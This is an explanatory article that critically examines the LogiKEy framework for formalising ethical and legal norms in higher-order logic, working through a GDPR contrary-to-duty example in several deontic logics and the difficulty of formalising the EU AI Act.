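# Criticisms and limits of the LogiKEy approach to machine ethics

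## What LogiKEy is and what its authors claim for it

LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology", is a method for writing ethical and legal rules in formal logic and testing them with theorem provers, programs that search for logical proofs. It is intended to control autonomous systems such as cars, robots and smart homes. A separate program would check each critical action against written norms before the system carries it out.

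*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) sets out the LogiKEy framework. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2020. Christoph Benzmüller, then at the Freie Universität Berlin and the University of Luxembourg, builds theorem provers. Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, both at Luxembourg, came from the study of normative reasoning. Benzmüller and the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson published a first version of the core technique in 2008, before it had the name LogiKEy. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) dates the name to Benzmüller's Luxembourg years, when Parent and van der Torre joined the work.

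### Norms outside the machine

In the 2020 paper, an AI planner proposes an action and a separate ethical reasoner, or ethical governor, checks it. The reasoner receives the proposal, the relevant facts and a set of formal norms, and returns a verdict with an explanation. The planner may be a neural network, a symbolic program or a mixture, because the reasoner checks the proposed action, not the computation behind it. The authors require this check at least for the most critical actions.

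*Value-Oriented Ethico-Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2021) motivates the approach by arguing that explanations after the event are poorly suited to preventing disasters. People can also inspect explicit norms. A smart home, one of the examples in the 2020 paper, processes personal data around the clock. If the data protection rules are written as formulas, a lawyer can dispute their wording and a program can report which rules a planned action would break.

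### Deontic logic and higher-order logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its usual notation, Op means "it ought to be the case that p". By definition, p is permitted when its negation is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p) and forbidden when its negation is obligatory (Fp = O¬p).

The simplest system of this kind is standard deontic logic (SDL, also KD). It adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

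- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "p implies q" ought to hold and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Obligations never conflict.

SDL also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. Many rival systems exist, mainly because SDL represents contrary-to-duty obligations poorly, which are obligations that apply once somebody has broken another obligation.

LogiKEy defines all of these systems inside one host language, classical higher-order logic (HOL), instead of building a new program for each. In first-order logic, the logic of most textbooks, "every" and "some" range only over things, but in HOL they also range over properties and functions. For example, HOL can directly express a principle that goes back to Leibniz, that x and y are the same object if every property of x is also a property of y. First-order logic has no direct way to write "every property". The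 version of HOL that LogiKEy uses comes from the logician Alonzo Church and gives each expression a type, such as individual, truth value, or function from individuals to truth values. These types prevent the paradoxes that unrestricted talk of properties would cause. HOL also has a notation for functions, in which λw. A stands for the function that takes w and returns the truth value of A.

### A shallow embedding, step by step

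HOL has no operator for obligation, so LogiKEy has to define one. The obvious definition, which makes O a function from truth values to truth values, fails because O would then treat all true sentences alike. If the front door is locked and the heating is on, and the door ought to be locked, it would follow that the heating ought to be on too. Benzmüller and colleagues lead their students into the same mistake with the verb "knows", and Isabelle then proves from the students' own definitions that a person who knows one truth knows every other truth.

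The solution is to let a sentence be true in some possible worlds, or ways things might be, and false in others. The embedding then takes four steps.

1. A proposition becomes a function from worlds to truth values. "The door is locked" is now the function that returns "true" for the worlds with a locked door and "false" for the rest.
2. The ordinary connectives work world by world. "Not p" is λw. ¬(p w), and "p implies q" is λw. (p w → q w).
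3. A relation R links each world w to the worlds that are ideal from its standpoint. "Obligatory p" becomes λw. ∀v (R w v → p v). In words, p is obligatory at w if p holds at every world v with R w v.
4. A formula is valid if it holds at every world: ∀w. p w.

These definitions are enough to give a basic modal logic called K. Axiom K follows from them, so nobody has to enter it separately. If O(p → q) and Op both hold at w, then p → q and p are both true at every ideal world v. So q is also true at every such world, and Oq holds at w.

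SDL adds one more condition, that every world w has at least one v with R w v. Without it, a world could have no ideal alternatives. "p holds at every ideal alternative" would then be true there for any p, so both Op and O¬p would hold. With the condition, if Op and O¬p both held at w, p would have to be both true and false at some ideal v. This is impossible, so axiom D is a theorem.

Logicians call this embedding shallow because an obligation formula is itself a HOL function. A deep embedding instead stores formulas as data and interprets them with a separate function. The shallow embedding lets a HOL prover work directly on deontic formulas. It is also short. The 2020 paper's encoding of system E, a more advanced logic, takes about 30 lines. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) concede that users of a shallow embedding lose tools that depend on a logic's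 own syntax, but they point out that a deep embedding can be used alongside it.

A definition can also fail to capture the intended logic, so the framework calls for a proof of faithfulness, which shows that the embedded logic validates exactly the formulas that the original logic validates. Benzmüller and colleagues treat this as their main test of an embedding's success, but they also recommend benchmark tests because a pen-and-paper proof cannot guarantee bug-free code. Machine-checked faithfulness proofs came later, first for propositional and first-order modal logic and then for monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets as well as individual objects.

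### Layers and tools

LogiKEy arranges its material in four layers. The 2020 paper numbers only the upper three, and later papers call the host logic L0.

| Layer | Content | In the smart home |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Host logic | HOL |
| L1 | Object logics and their combinations | SDL or a rival deontic logic |
| L2 | Ethical and legal theories | Data protection rules as formulas |
| L3 | Applications | A check on what this home is about to do with its data |

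Each layer depends on the ones below it, but a problem found in a higher layer can lead to changes in a lower one. If the rules at L2 yield an absurd conclusion, the fault may lie in the logic at L1, and the method allows the user to change that logic as well as the rules. A project need not use every layer. For example, *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) tests extensions of system E and needs no legal theory.

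Before writing any formulas at L2, users have to decide how much detail to keep, which concepts need their own symbols, whether the text means "all" or "some", and which modal notions (obligation, necessity, time) it relies on. They choose a logic only after making these decisions. The authors advise running consistency checks throughout the formalisation, partly to catch errors and partly to find out early whether the provers can handle it.

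Most of this happens in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs and helps construct them. Two of its tools do most of the searching. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to several external provers. If one succeeds, the user gets a short proof command that Isabelle can check independently. Nitpick searches for a finite model, which consists of a few worlds, the R links between them, and a record of which sentences hold in each world. A model in which the conjecture fails, called a countermodel, refutes the conjecture. A model in which all the rules hold shows that they are consistent.

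The two tools therefore suit different questions. The user needs a proof to show that an obligation follows from a regulation, and a model to show that it does not follow or that two regulations are compatible. Sometimes neither tool finds anything before its time runs out. The question then stays open, because a failed search for a proof does not refute the claim and a failed search for a finite model does not prove a contradiction.

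### The claims of 2020

Benzmüller and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that the logic itself stays open to change. They write that the quest for the most suitable deontic logic "is still open", and they expect it to remain so for quite some time. *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, an earlier paper by Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, proposed a flexible platform because there was no consensus on the best logic and because the answer might depend on the application. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) provides some evidence of this flexibility. In a small example, switching between two definitions of obligation requires only importing a different file. Both definitions share one notation, though, and moving to a logic with a different form of obligation can mean rewriting the rules.

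The second claim is that LogiKEy can reuse existing provers. Writing a good prover for even one ambitious deontic logic is tedious and takes expertise. With embeddings, existing HOL provers work for every logic at L1, and any improvement in those provers benefits LogiKEy without further work. This is the least controversial part of the proposal, since it follows almost directly from the construction.

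The authors' claim about undecidability needs more care. A logic is undecidable if no algorithm can always determine, in a finite time, whether a given formula is valid. If a prover has found no proof after an hour, the user therefore cannot in general tell whether it needs more time or no proof exists.

HOL is undecidable, and the authors expect this to put off many researchers in knowledge representation. But they claim that undecidability "often does not hinder efficient experimentation". They argue that many deontic problems are decidable in their original logic, and that the embedding translates these into decidable fragments of HOL, for which Isabelle can use specialised solvers.

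Two case studies support the claim in the 2020 paper. One is a small data protection example. The other is an argument by the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally committed to accepting that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the argument in a combination of a deontic logic with a logic for context-dependent words such as "I". Isabelle verified the derivation, and the automated provers exposed some minor flaws, which the two repaired. This is impressive for so contested an argument, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote out the main steps themselves, following Gewirth, and left the gaps between steps to the provers. The result is therefore good evidence that HOL works for a patient person using a proof assistant, but much weaker evidence that it would work in an unattended checker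 that has to answer in real time.

Benzmüller has since also argued that expressive power can make proofs easier to find. The 2026 teaching chapter uses an inference by the logician George Boolos whose shortest first-order proof, in the kind of calculus that automated provers use, has more steps than anyone could ever write down. Benzmüller and colleagues report that the provers finish in milliseconds when given one higher-order definition, but a person has to supply that definition.

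In 2020 the authors hoped to "revolutionize the field of formal ethics" and to open the design of normative theories to non-specialists. They described deployment in cars, smart homes and social robots as future research, and did not claim to have a working governor. They described their data protection example as a first step in assessment.

### Where the objections come from

Published criticism that names LogiKEy is scarce. A short search found none from outside the circle of its developers, which may only mean that few outsiders have used it. *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms* (Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues, 2023) compares six programs for checking legal compliance and does not include LogiKEy, though it does not aim for a complete list.

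The developers have themselves raised the objection that a method with a single classical host logic only pretends to be neutral between logics. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that they chose HOL for practical reasons, namely its expressiveness and mature tools, and that another host could replace it. The answer is fair in principle, but nearly all existing LogiKEy work depends on HOL's tools, so replacing it would take a lot of work. They also acknowledge that axioms added on top of an embedding can introduce contradictions. An embedding made purely of definitions avoids this danger, but a legal theory at L2 has to add axioms.

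Four difficulties remain, and they have different origins. The first is choosing a logic, since LogiKEy's authors admit that no deontic logic has prevailed. General work on machine ethics raises a similar problem about choosing an ethical theory. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who favour logic-based ethics, report in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues) that the main ethical theories are each inconsistent with the others, so someone must also choose which to formalise.

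Other approaches mostly share the difficulty of writing the rules down. Robaldo, in *Deontic Logic Reified*, notes that symbolic representations take substantial manual effort to build and maintain; an earlier formalisation of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation ran to 966 formulae. Louise Dennis, writing with Nallur and colleagues, points out that the encoding can also be wrong even where the reasoning is correct. For example, a smart home that must never intend a harmful consequence should switch on the lights for an evacuation at night, but if its designers have listed electricity use as an intended harm, it will correctly reason that it must leave them off. LogiKEy's authors accept a related point about law, where drafters often leave terms vague on purpose. They write that their method "does not eliminate" the problem but helps experts to explore possible readings by computer.

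LogiKEy's developers report that difficulty getting answers from the provers was a limit in their own experiments, including those in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025).

The last difficulty is connecting formulas to the world, and it too affects logic-based machine ethics in general. A prover takes "this data was processed unlawfully" as a premise, and some other component has to establish that it is true. Nallur and colleagues disagree about whether artificial moral agents already exist, but they agree that it is often hard to identify when an ethical principle applies in a given situation, and that testing and monitoring after deployment are therefore essential. Recent work on this problem includes *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which joins language models to LogiKEy's embedded logics.

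## One data protection rule in competing deontic logics

The data protection example in the 2020 paper is small enough to work through by hand, and its outcome depends on the logic chosen at L1. Benzmüller and colleagues take two rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and add a third from outside it. The GDPR calls the organisation responsible for the data the controller.

- **Lawfulness:** a controller must process personal data lawfully (Article 5).
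- **Erasure:** a controller who has processed data unlawfully must erase them without delay (Article 17).
- **Retention:** a controller who has processed data lawfully must keep them, for instance because an agreement with the customer requires it.

They then suppose that a controller has unlawfully processed the data of Peter, a European. The intended answer is plainly that the controller should erase the data.

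The erasure rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after someone has broken the lawfulness rule. Such obligations are common in regulation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* gives the example of Article 20, which requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that does not conform to the Act. An ethical governor depends on rules like these after a violation.

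### The contradiction in SDL

For Peter's data, the 2020 encoding in standard deontic logic comes down to three formulas:

- Lawfulness: O lawful
- Erasure: ¬lawful → O erase
- Retention: O(lawful → ¬erase)

The full encoding quantifies over all data and mentions GDPR protection in each rule. Peter's data have that protection in every world, so it makes no difference here. The contradiction takes six lines:

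1. ¬lawful (the fact of the breach)
2. O lawful (lawfulness rule)
3. O erase (from line 1 and the erasure rule)
4. O(lawful → ¬erase) (retention rule)
5. O¬erase (from lines 2 and 4, by axiom K)
6. Lines 3 and 5 together contradict axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations.

Isabelle proves the contradiction within a few milliseconds, and Nitpick finds no model. The two GDPR rules are consistent by themselves, since an ideal world could contain data that the controller processed lawfully and then erased. The contradiction arises when the retention rule is added.

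Benzmüller and colleagues also ask whether anyone ought to kill Mary, whom the rules do not concern. Isabelle proves that somebody ought to. Axiom D turns the conflicting obligations into a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic, but Isabelle's proof does not use that axiom. By lines 3 and 5, the controller both erases and does not erase the data in every ideal world. No world can be like that, so there are no ideal worlds to serve as counterexamples, and "somebody kills Mary in every ideal world" is true. Dropping axiom D to allow conflicting obligations would therefore not block this result.

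### Chisholm's paradox

The fault might lie in the encoding instead of the logic, because the O stands outside the conditional in the retention rule and inside it in the erasure rule. Moving the O does not help much, however, as a puzzle published by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963 shows. In Chisholm's puzzle, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four sentences are consistent in English, and none follows from the others.

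SDL offers two positions for the O in each conditional, and so four readings. In their 2026 teaching chapter, Benzmüller and colleagues report how each one fails:

| If he goes, he ought to tell | If he does not go, he ought not to tell | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O¬tell | The four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | The rule against telling follows from "he ought to go" |
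| go → O tell | ¬go → O¬tell | The rule for telling follows from "he does not go" |
| go → O tell | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Both rules follow from other sentences |

The redundant rules are a real defect. O(¬go → ¬tell) follows from "he ought to go" because Jones goes in every ideal world, and a conditional is true wherever its first half is false. O(¬go → tell) follows for the same reason, so O(¬go → ¬tell) gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home.

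The GDPR encoding has the pattern of the table's top row, with "lawful" for "go" and "keep" for "tell". Putting the O inside both conditionals removes the contradiction. The retention rule becomes lawful → O¬erase, which has no effect on Peter's data, and O erase remains. A controller who only wants to know what to do next would get the right answer. But O lawful still holds, so in every ideal world the controller processes the data lawfully and then erases them, which the retention rule was meant to prevent.

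### System E and the duty that does not detach

Benzmüller and colleagues turn instead to system E, a dyadic deontic logic by Lennart Åqvist. Its basic formula, O(q/p), means "q is obligatory, given p". The semantics ranks worlds by how good they are, and O(q/p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional obligation Oq is short for O(q/⊤), where ⊤ is true in every world, so Oq is true when q holds in all the best worlds overall.

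For Peter's data the rules become O(lawful/⊤), O(erase/¬lawful) and O(¬erase/lawful). Three worlds, from best to worst, satisfy them all:

1. The controller processes the data lawfully and keeps them.
2. The controller processes the data unlawfully and erases them.
3. The controller processes the data unlawfully and keeps them.

The best world overall is lawful, the best lawful world is one without erasure, and the best unlawful world is one with it. World 3 can be the actual world, so the breach is consistent with the rules. If Mary is alive in all three worlds, nobody ought to kill her. In the full encoding, Nitpick also finds a model of the rules and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

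Benzmüller and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one compared with the explosion in SDL. But they run only three queries in system E, about a model, a contradiction and Mary. They do not ask whether the controller should erase the data, though they had asked this in SDL. Under the ranking above, the controller keeps the data in the best world overall, so O¬erase is true and O erase is false, even with world 3 as the actual world.

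O¬erase follows from the axioms of system E, so the ranking does not cause the problem. The axiom Sh turns O(¬erase/lawful) into O(lawful → ¬erase/⊤). The axiom COK, the conditional version of K, combines this with O(lawful/⊤) to give O(¬erase/⊤). The derivation does not use the breach, so adding the breach as a fact cannot cancel the conclusion. System E also lacks factual detachment, the rule that would lead from O(erase/¬lawful) and ¬lawful to O erase.

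Making the breach true in every world of the model would force detachment, and O erase would follow. But the lawfulness rule requires the best worlds to be lawful, and no world would be. There would therefore be no best worlds, and every obligation would hold, including the one to kill Mary.

This is a serious problem for a machine that has to act. Suppose a smart home's planner proposes to delete Peter's record. A governor that checks the proposal against the unconditional obligations would block the deletion, even though the GDPR requires it. A better-designed governor would derive what is obligatory given that the controller processed the data unlawfully, and would get the right answer from the erasure rule. But somebody has to decide which facts belong in the condition, because O(erase/¬lawful) does not imply O(erase/¬lawful ∧ p) for a further fact p. That is the right result if p is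 a court order to preserve the data, but not if p is an irrelevant fact, such as that today is Tuesday. A governor that put every available fact into the condition might therefore derive no useful obligation.

### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a dyadic logic that deals with detachment directly. It distinguishes what is obligatory in the circumstances from what would have been obligatory ideally. Each world has a set of alternatives that are still open in fact and a wider set of those that were potentially open. Actual obligations depend on the narrower set and ideal obligations on the wider one.

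Once nobody can undo the breach, every alternative still open to the controller is unlawful. Erasing and keeping the data are both still possible, so the erasure rule yields an actual obligation to erase. The ideal obligation to process the data lawfully remains, which shows that the controller has violated it. This is close to how a lawyer would describe the case. But the machine needs information about which facts can no longer be changed, and that may itself be a legal question.

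In *LogiKEy workbench*, a collection of Isabelle files, Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues (2020) encode the GDPR example in this logic as well as in SDL and system E, and report "intuitive" answers. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* had already run a simpler version with only unconditional obligations. The provers derived that the controller ought to erase the data, while Nitpick found a countermodel to the claim that the controller ought to keep them. Carmo and Jones's semantics specifies directly which propositions are obligatory in which context, so an obligation need not extend to everything that follows from it, which blocks line 5 of the SDL derivation.

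Some of the conditions that Carmo and Jones place on these specifications conflict with each other. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen discussed this in a 2017 article in *Studia Logica*, and Benzmüller and colleagues mention it as a limitation of the logic. The GDPR example produces a conflict of this kind. One condition widens contexts, so if erasure is obligatory given unlawful processing, then "erase if unlawful" is obligatory in general. Another narrows them, so a general obligation also holds in any narrower context where somebody can still fulfil it.

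A context might contain only two possibilities. In the first, the controller has processed the data unlawfully and kept them, and Mary lives. In the second, the controller has processed them lawfully, and somebody kills Mary. "Erase if unlawful" is true only in the second, so killing Mary is obligatory in this context. A general duty not to kill Mary also carries over to this context and gives the opposite result. The context is contrived and might never arise for a governor. Still, the logic that gives the best answer about Peter's data has a known fault in its foundations, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formalisation of Gewirth's argument uses an extension of that logic.

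### Starting from the norms

System E and the logic of Carmo and Jones both evaluate obligations in possible worlds. Input/output logic, which van der Torre developed with David Makinson, starts from norms. Each norm is a pair (a, b), read "if a, then b". The logic takes the facts as input, selects the norms whose conditions they satisfy, and outputs the obligations.

The simplest version of input/output logic handles Peter's case without contradiction. The input is that the controller processed the data unlawfully. This triggers the erasure rule but not the retention rule, so the output includes "erase" but not "do not erase". It also includes "process lawfully", although it is too late for that, because the lawfulness rule has no condition beyond GDPR protection. A stronger version feeds its outputs back in as inputs, so "process lawfully" triggers the retention rule and the contradiction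 returns. Anyone who adopts input/output logic must therefore still choose between its versions.

This approach is attractive for law because, as Benzmüller and colleagues note, it can represent rules that define legal terms, rules that command, and rules whose conclusions hold only presumptively. But it is harder to embed in HOL because its semantics is a procedure rather than a definition of truth at a world. In 2020 LogiKEy had experimental embeddings of the two simplest versions, but the workbench's GDPR files did not use them.

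### Who chooses the logic

Given the same rules and the same breach, SDL yields both "erase" and "do not erase", system E yields an unconditional "do not erase", and Carmo and Jones's logic yields "erase". LogiKEy makes these differences easy to find, but it cannot show which logic is right. This objection applies to every logic-based approach to machine ethics, but it is particularly relevant to LogiKEy because the framework lets its users change the logic.

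Users choose a logic by comparing what it implies with what they expect. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* rejects SDL in this way and speaks of the rival logic's "desired behaviour". This is reasonable in Mary's case, since nobody thinks a data breach is a reason to kill her. But the expectation that the controller should erase Peter's data is a legal judgement, and anyone who picks a logic to match it builds that judgement into the machine. Users cannot apply the test to new cases where people have no settled expectation.

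Even a familiar rule can leave open which deontic logic to use. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) describes a hypothetical privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order but accepts its prompt destruction as a defence. Destruction therefore excuses the breach, whereas in the GDPR example erasure is a further duty and does not excuse it. Ranking worlds where the information is collected and destroyed among the best is one way to try to express this excuse, but it would make the illegal collection count as permitted. Because the act also allows an organisation to collect medical information if it is permitted to collect personal information, collecting medical information would then be permitted too. Whether a remedy is a duty, an excuse or a permission is a question for lawyers, and the answer restricts which logics are suitable.

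Benzmüller and colleagues reply that they no longer aim for a single standard deontic logic, only for a single framework. This is a good answer for research, because a researcher can run the example in several logics, learn that SDL explodes, and publish the comparison. One later experiment compares embedded logics by their results in a system with language models. The reply also has practical merit because the choice of logic is in a file that a critic can read and replace.

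It works less well for a governor, which has to return one verdict. Running several logics and acting only when they agree would help with Mary, but in Peter's case system E and Carmo and Jones's logic disagree about the unconditional duty. The governor could refer such cases to a person, but in contrary-to-duty cases something has already gone wrong, and delay may be harmful. Proving that an embedding is faithful does not show that the logic is suitable, since the embedding of SDL is faithful and still makes killing Mary obligatory. None of these encodings represents the controller as the one who has the duty, which would require a logic of agency.

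### The classical host

The charge that LogiKEy is monism in disguise concerns the classical host logic beneath the deontic logics. The GDPR example counts against a strong form of this charge, that classical logic ultimately decides everything. SDL, system E and Carmo and Jones's logic give different results for Peter's data even though they share the same host, so the host does not determine the result.

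In the 2026 position paper *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller and colleagues distinguish a foundation, which commits its users to certain principles, from a methodology, which makes the principles an object of study. They mainly contrast their approach with the philosopher Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*, a single system meant to be rich enough for both mathematics and metaphysics. When Daniel Kirchner and colleagues embedded Zalta's system in HOL, their work with Isabelle revealed that a known paradox had returned unnoticed. This is good evidence that a classical host logic can be used to examine a theory with quite different commitments. Benzmüller and colleagues add that an embedded logic can also host others.

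A weaker form of the charge still holds, because users can overlook defaults in the encoding. In the GDPR files, "all data" ranges over the same two records in every world, so an erased record still belongs to the domain. The 2020 paper explains that a few lines of code can make the domain vary from world to world, but users have to realise that they may want this. Reasoning about the embedded logics also stays classical. Users can embed a logic in which some statements are neither true nor false, but in HOL the claim that a formula is valid in that logic is either true or false.

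Another concern is whether a shallow embedding captures the logic it is meant to represent. Until recently, the evidence was mostly proofs on paper. In 2025, Benzmüller defined both a shallow and a deep embedding of propositional modal logic in Isabelle, which checked a proof that the two agree. He and Kirchner did the same for monadic second-order logic in 2026. They also verified the soundness, completeness and consistency of a deep embedding of HOL inside HOL, according to the teaching chapter.

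These results resolve the concern for the logics they cover. For system E and for Carmo and Jones's logic, the faithfulness proofs published with the 2020 work are pen-and-paper proofs. The proof for system E covers only its propositional form, while the GDPR example uses "all". This does not affect the example, because with two records and two people every "all" is shorthand for a finite conjunction, but a formalisation of the whole regulation could not rely on this.

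## The EU AI Act and the cost of formalising law

The data protection example uses three rules, while the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has 113 articles, which bind providers, importers, public authorities and others. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lara Lawniczak and Benzmüller work out which logics a formal version of the Act would need and try out a few samples in Isabelle.

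### Reading the Act by hand

Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the Act several times, looking for something different each time, and sorted their findings with mind maps and tables. "Shall" usually marks an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" a permission. Even this takes judgement, because "shall" in a statute sometimes defines or establishes something instead of commanding it. Other features of the Act call for further logics, most of which the two have not yet tried:

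| Feature of the Act | Suggested logic | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, prohibitions, permissions | SDL | Part of Article 5, on banned practices |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations | Carmo and Jones's logic, or system E | Selected cases, in Carmo and Jones's logic |
| Duties of particular agents | A logic of agency | Three trial logics |
| Beliefs | Epistemic logic | Nothing |
| Time | Temporal logic | Only as part of one agency logic |
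| Exceptions | Non-monotonic logic | Nothing |
| Vagueness | Fuzzy logic | Nothing |

A logic of agency has a formula for "agent a sees to it that F". Without such a logic, a formalised rule can require that a quality management system exist, but not that the provider set it up. Epistemic logic represents what agents know and believe. Formalising the Act requires it because the duty to correct a faulty system falls on providers that "consider or have reason to consider" the system faulty, whether or not it actually is.

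Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for certain aims. Unlike non-monotonic logic, classical logic does not let new information cancel a conclusion, so the exception has to be written into the rule's condition. A prover must then establish that the use is not strictly necessary for any of those aims before it can derive the ban.

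Fuzzy logic gives each sentence a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which is a doubtful fit for law. If it is true to degree 0.7 that using the cameras is "strictly necessary", the police still need a threshold to know whether they may switch them on, and setting that threshold is a further legal decision.

Article 20 combines these features. It imposes a contrary-to-duty obligation on a particular agent, the provider. The obligation depends on what the provider believes, applies "immediately", and requires correction, withdrawal or recall "as appropriate". The encoded version keeps only the contrary-to-duty part, as a duty to inform the authorities if a high-risk system does not comply. Under the formula, a provider therefore has a duty even if it could not have known of a fault, but has none if it reasonably but wrongly suspects one.

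Sometimes the logic needed to formalise a provision depends on how it is read. Under Article 30, authorities may approve only testing bodies that have met certain requirements. Under Article 36, authorities must investigate if an approved body "no longer" meets the requirements. Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that, strictly read, the requirements apply only before approval, so a body that later falls short has not violated Article 30. On this reading, the duty to investigate is an ordinary obligation, but formalising it requires a logic of time. If the formaliser ignores time and states that approved bodies ought to meet the requirements, the duty to investigate becomes a contrary-to-duty obligation.

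### "Must not" or "need not"

Researchers in symbolic AI call this kind of work the knowledge-engineering bottleneck. Experts have to turn what they know into formulas by hand, and each formula requires decisions. The AI Act study is a very clear example of this problem, which is not specific to LogiKEy.

To treat Article 20 as a contrary-to-duty case, Lawniczak and Benzmüller give it the four-part form of Chisholm's puzzle. The Act supplies the duty to comply and the duty to correct a system that does not comply. They regard a third sentence as implicit: if the system complies, the provider "must not" take corrective action. In a footnote they acknowledge a suggestion that "need not" might be more appropriate, and leave the difference for later work. The two readings are different formulas:

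- Must not: O(comply → ¬correct)
- Need not: comply → ¬O correct

A provider that recalls a compliant system as a precaution does wrong under the first, but only does more than it has to under the second, which is surely closer to the law.

The choice also affects the case against SDL. With "must not", the four sentences contradict each other in SDL, as the rules about Peter's data did, but with "need not" they are consistent, because the third sentence then has no effect on a system that fails to comply. Even then, SDL is a poor fit, because it would still place the correction in every ideal world, where the system complies anyway. But the contradiction, the most striking reason for leaving SDL, depends here on the translation of one word that is not in the Act.

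The Act forbids importers to place a non-conforming system on the market. The corresponding formula, the third in the encoding of importers' duties, instead makes it obligatory that, if a system conforms, it is not "not on the market". Taken literally, this means importers ought to sell every system that conforms. Nitpick correctly finds a model of these rules because they are consistent, even though they misstate the Act.

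The encoding of Article 5 also differs from the Act in scope. The Act's ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character, applies to private companies as well as public bodies. The formula covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. The European Commission's 2021 draft had this restriction, so the formula may be based on that draft. Sledgehammer proved the judgement that Lawniczak and Benzmüller expected in a test case, and Nitpick refuted one that lacked a necessary condition. Both tests were sound, but neither could show that a private company's scoring system would pass the check. To find such errors, someone has to compare the formulas with the current text, and repeat the comparison whenever the text changes.

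### Choices in ethics and property law

LogiKEy's larger case studies involve similar choices. In the formalisation of Gewirth's argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat "freedom and well-being" as a single undefined predicate, whose meaning comes only from the axioms they add. One axiom makes freedom and well-being necessary for any purpose whatever. Another makes being a purposive agent essential to anyone who is one. They define a right as follows:

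RightTo a φ = Oᵢ(∀b. ¬InterferesWith b (φ a))

In the formalisation, a has a right to φ if, ideally, nobody interferes with a's having φ. Benzmüller and colleagues note that the definition could have used the actual obligation of Carmo and Jones's logic instead of the ideal one. The definition covers only non-interference, so a right to be helped would need a different formula. For simplicity, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also left tenses out of their logic for words such as "I" (*Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, 2020). A critic of Gewirth can therefore accept that Isabelle verified the derivation and still reject the conclusion, by rejecting one of these definitions or axioms. Formalisation helps the critic see exactly where to object, but it does not settle the moral question.

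The property law study, *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2024), concerns disputes over the ownership of wild animals. In the best-known such dispute, *Pierson v. Post* (1805), one man killed and took a fox that another was chasing with hounds, and a New York court ruled for the man who took it. Legal certainty is a reason to tie ownership to possession, while the freedom to pursue one's activities is a reason to favour the man chasing the fox.

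Bertram Lomfeld, a legal philosopher, holds that legal rules settle conflicts between values. On this view, a rule has the form (E₁ ∧ E₂) ⇒ A ≻ B, which means that if facts E₁ and E₂ hold, value A outweighs value B. For example, if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed, health security outweighs freedom of movement. The formalisation takes its values from Lomfeld's list of eight principles and ranks them without numerical weights. Users must also supply ordinary knowledge about the world before the rules can apply to a case. Lomfeld himself assessed whether the formalisation was adequate, which is a good check that the formulas match his theory but little evidence that the theory matches what courts do.

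More recent LogiKEy work includes *Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties* (2025), by Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues, which automates a logic for the right to know and applies it to the GDPR. The logic comes from *A Dynamic Logic of the Right to Know*, in which Li and Markovich distinguish several meanings of that right and formalise one, the "power to know". If the holder of this power asks whether something is the case, the other party becomes obliged to announce the true answer. A right to be informed without asking would be a different right.

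*Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy* (Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich, 2026) formalises a right whose legal status is unsettled. Some lawyers treat mental privacy as a special case of privacy, and others base it on freedom of thought. The choice affects the formalisation because, according to *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), privacy and the right to be forgotten concern what the duty-bearer knows, whereas freedom of belief concerns the right-holder's own state of mind. The paper on mental privacy introduces a new logic that combines the two approaches. This is a sensible use of LogiKEy's flexibility, because the formalisation can proceed before lawyers agree, but a governor would still need to know which duties the law imposes.

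### The reply on vague terms

LogiKEy's developers reply that people and theorem provers can refine interpretations of vague legal terms together, though they do not claim to remove the vagueness. Benzmüller and colleagues would ideally give this work to a team of logicians, lawyers, ethicists and practitioners from the field concerned. The team proposes a precise reading of a term, the tools compute what follows from it and check whether it is consistent with the other rules, and the team revises the reading.

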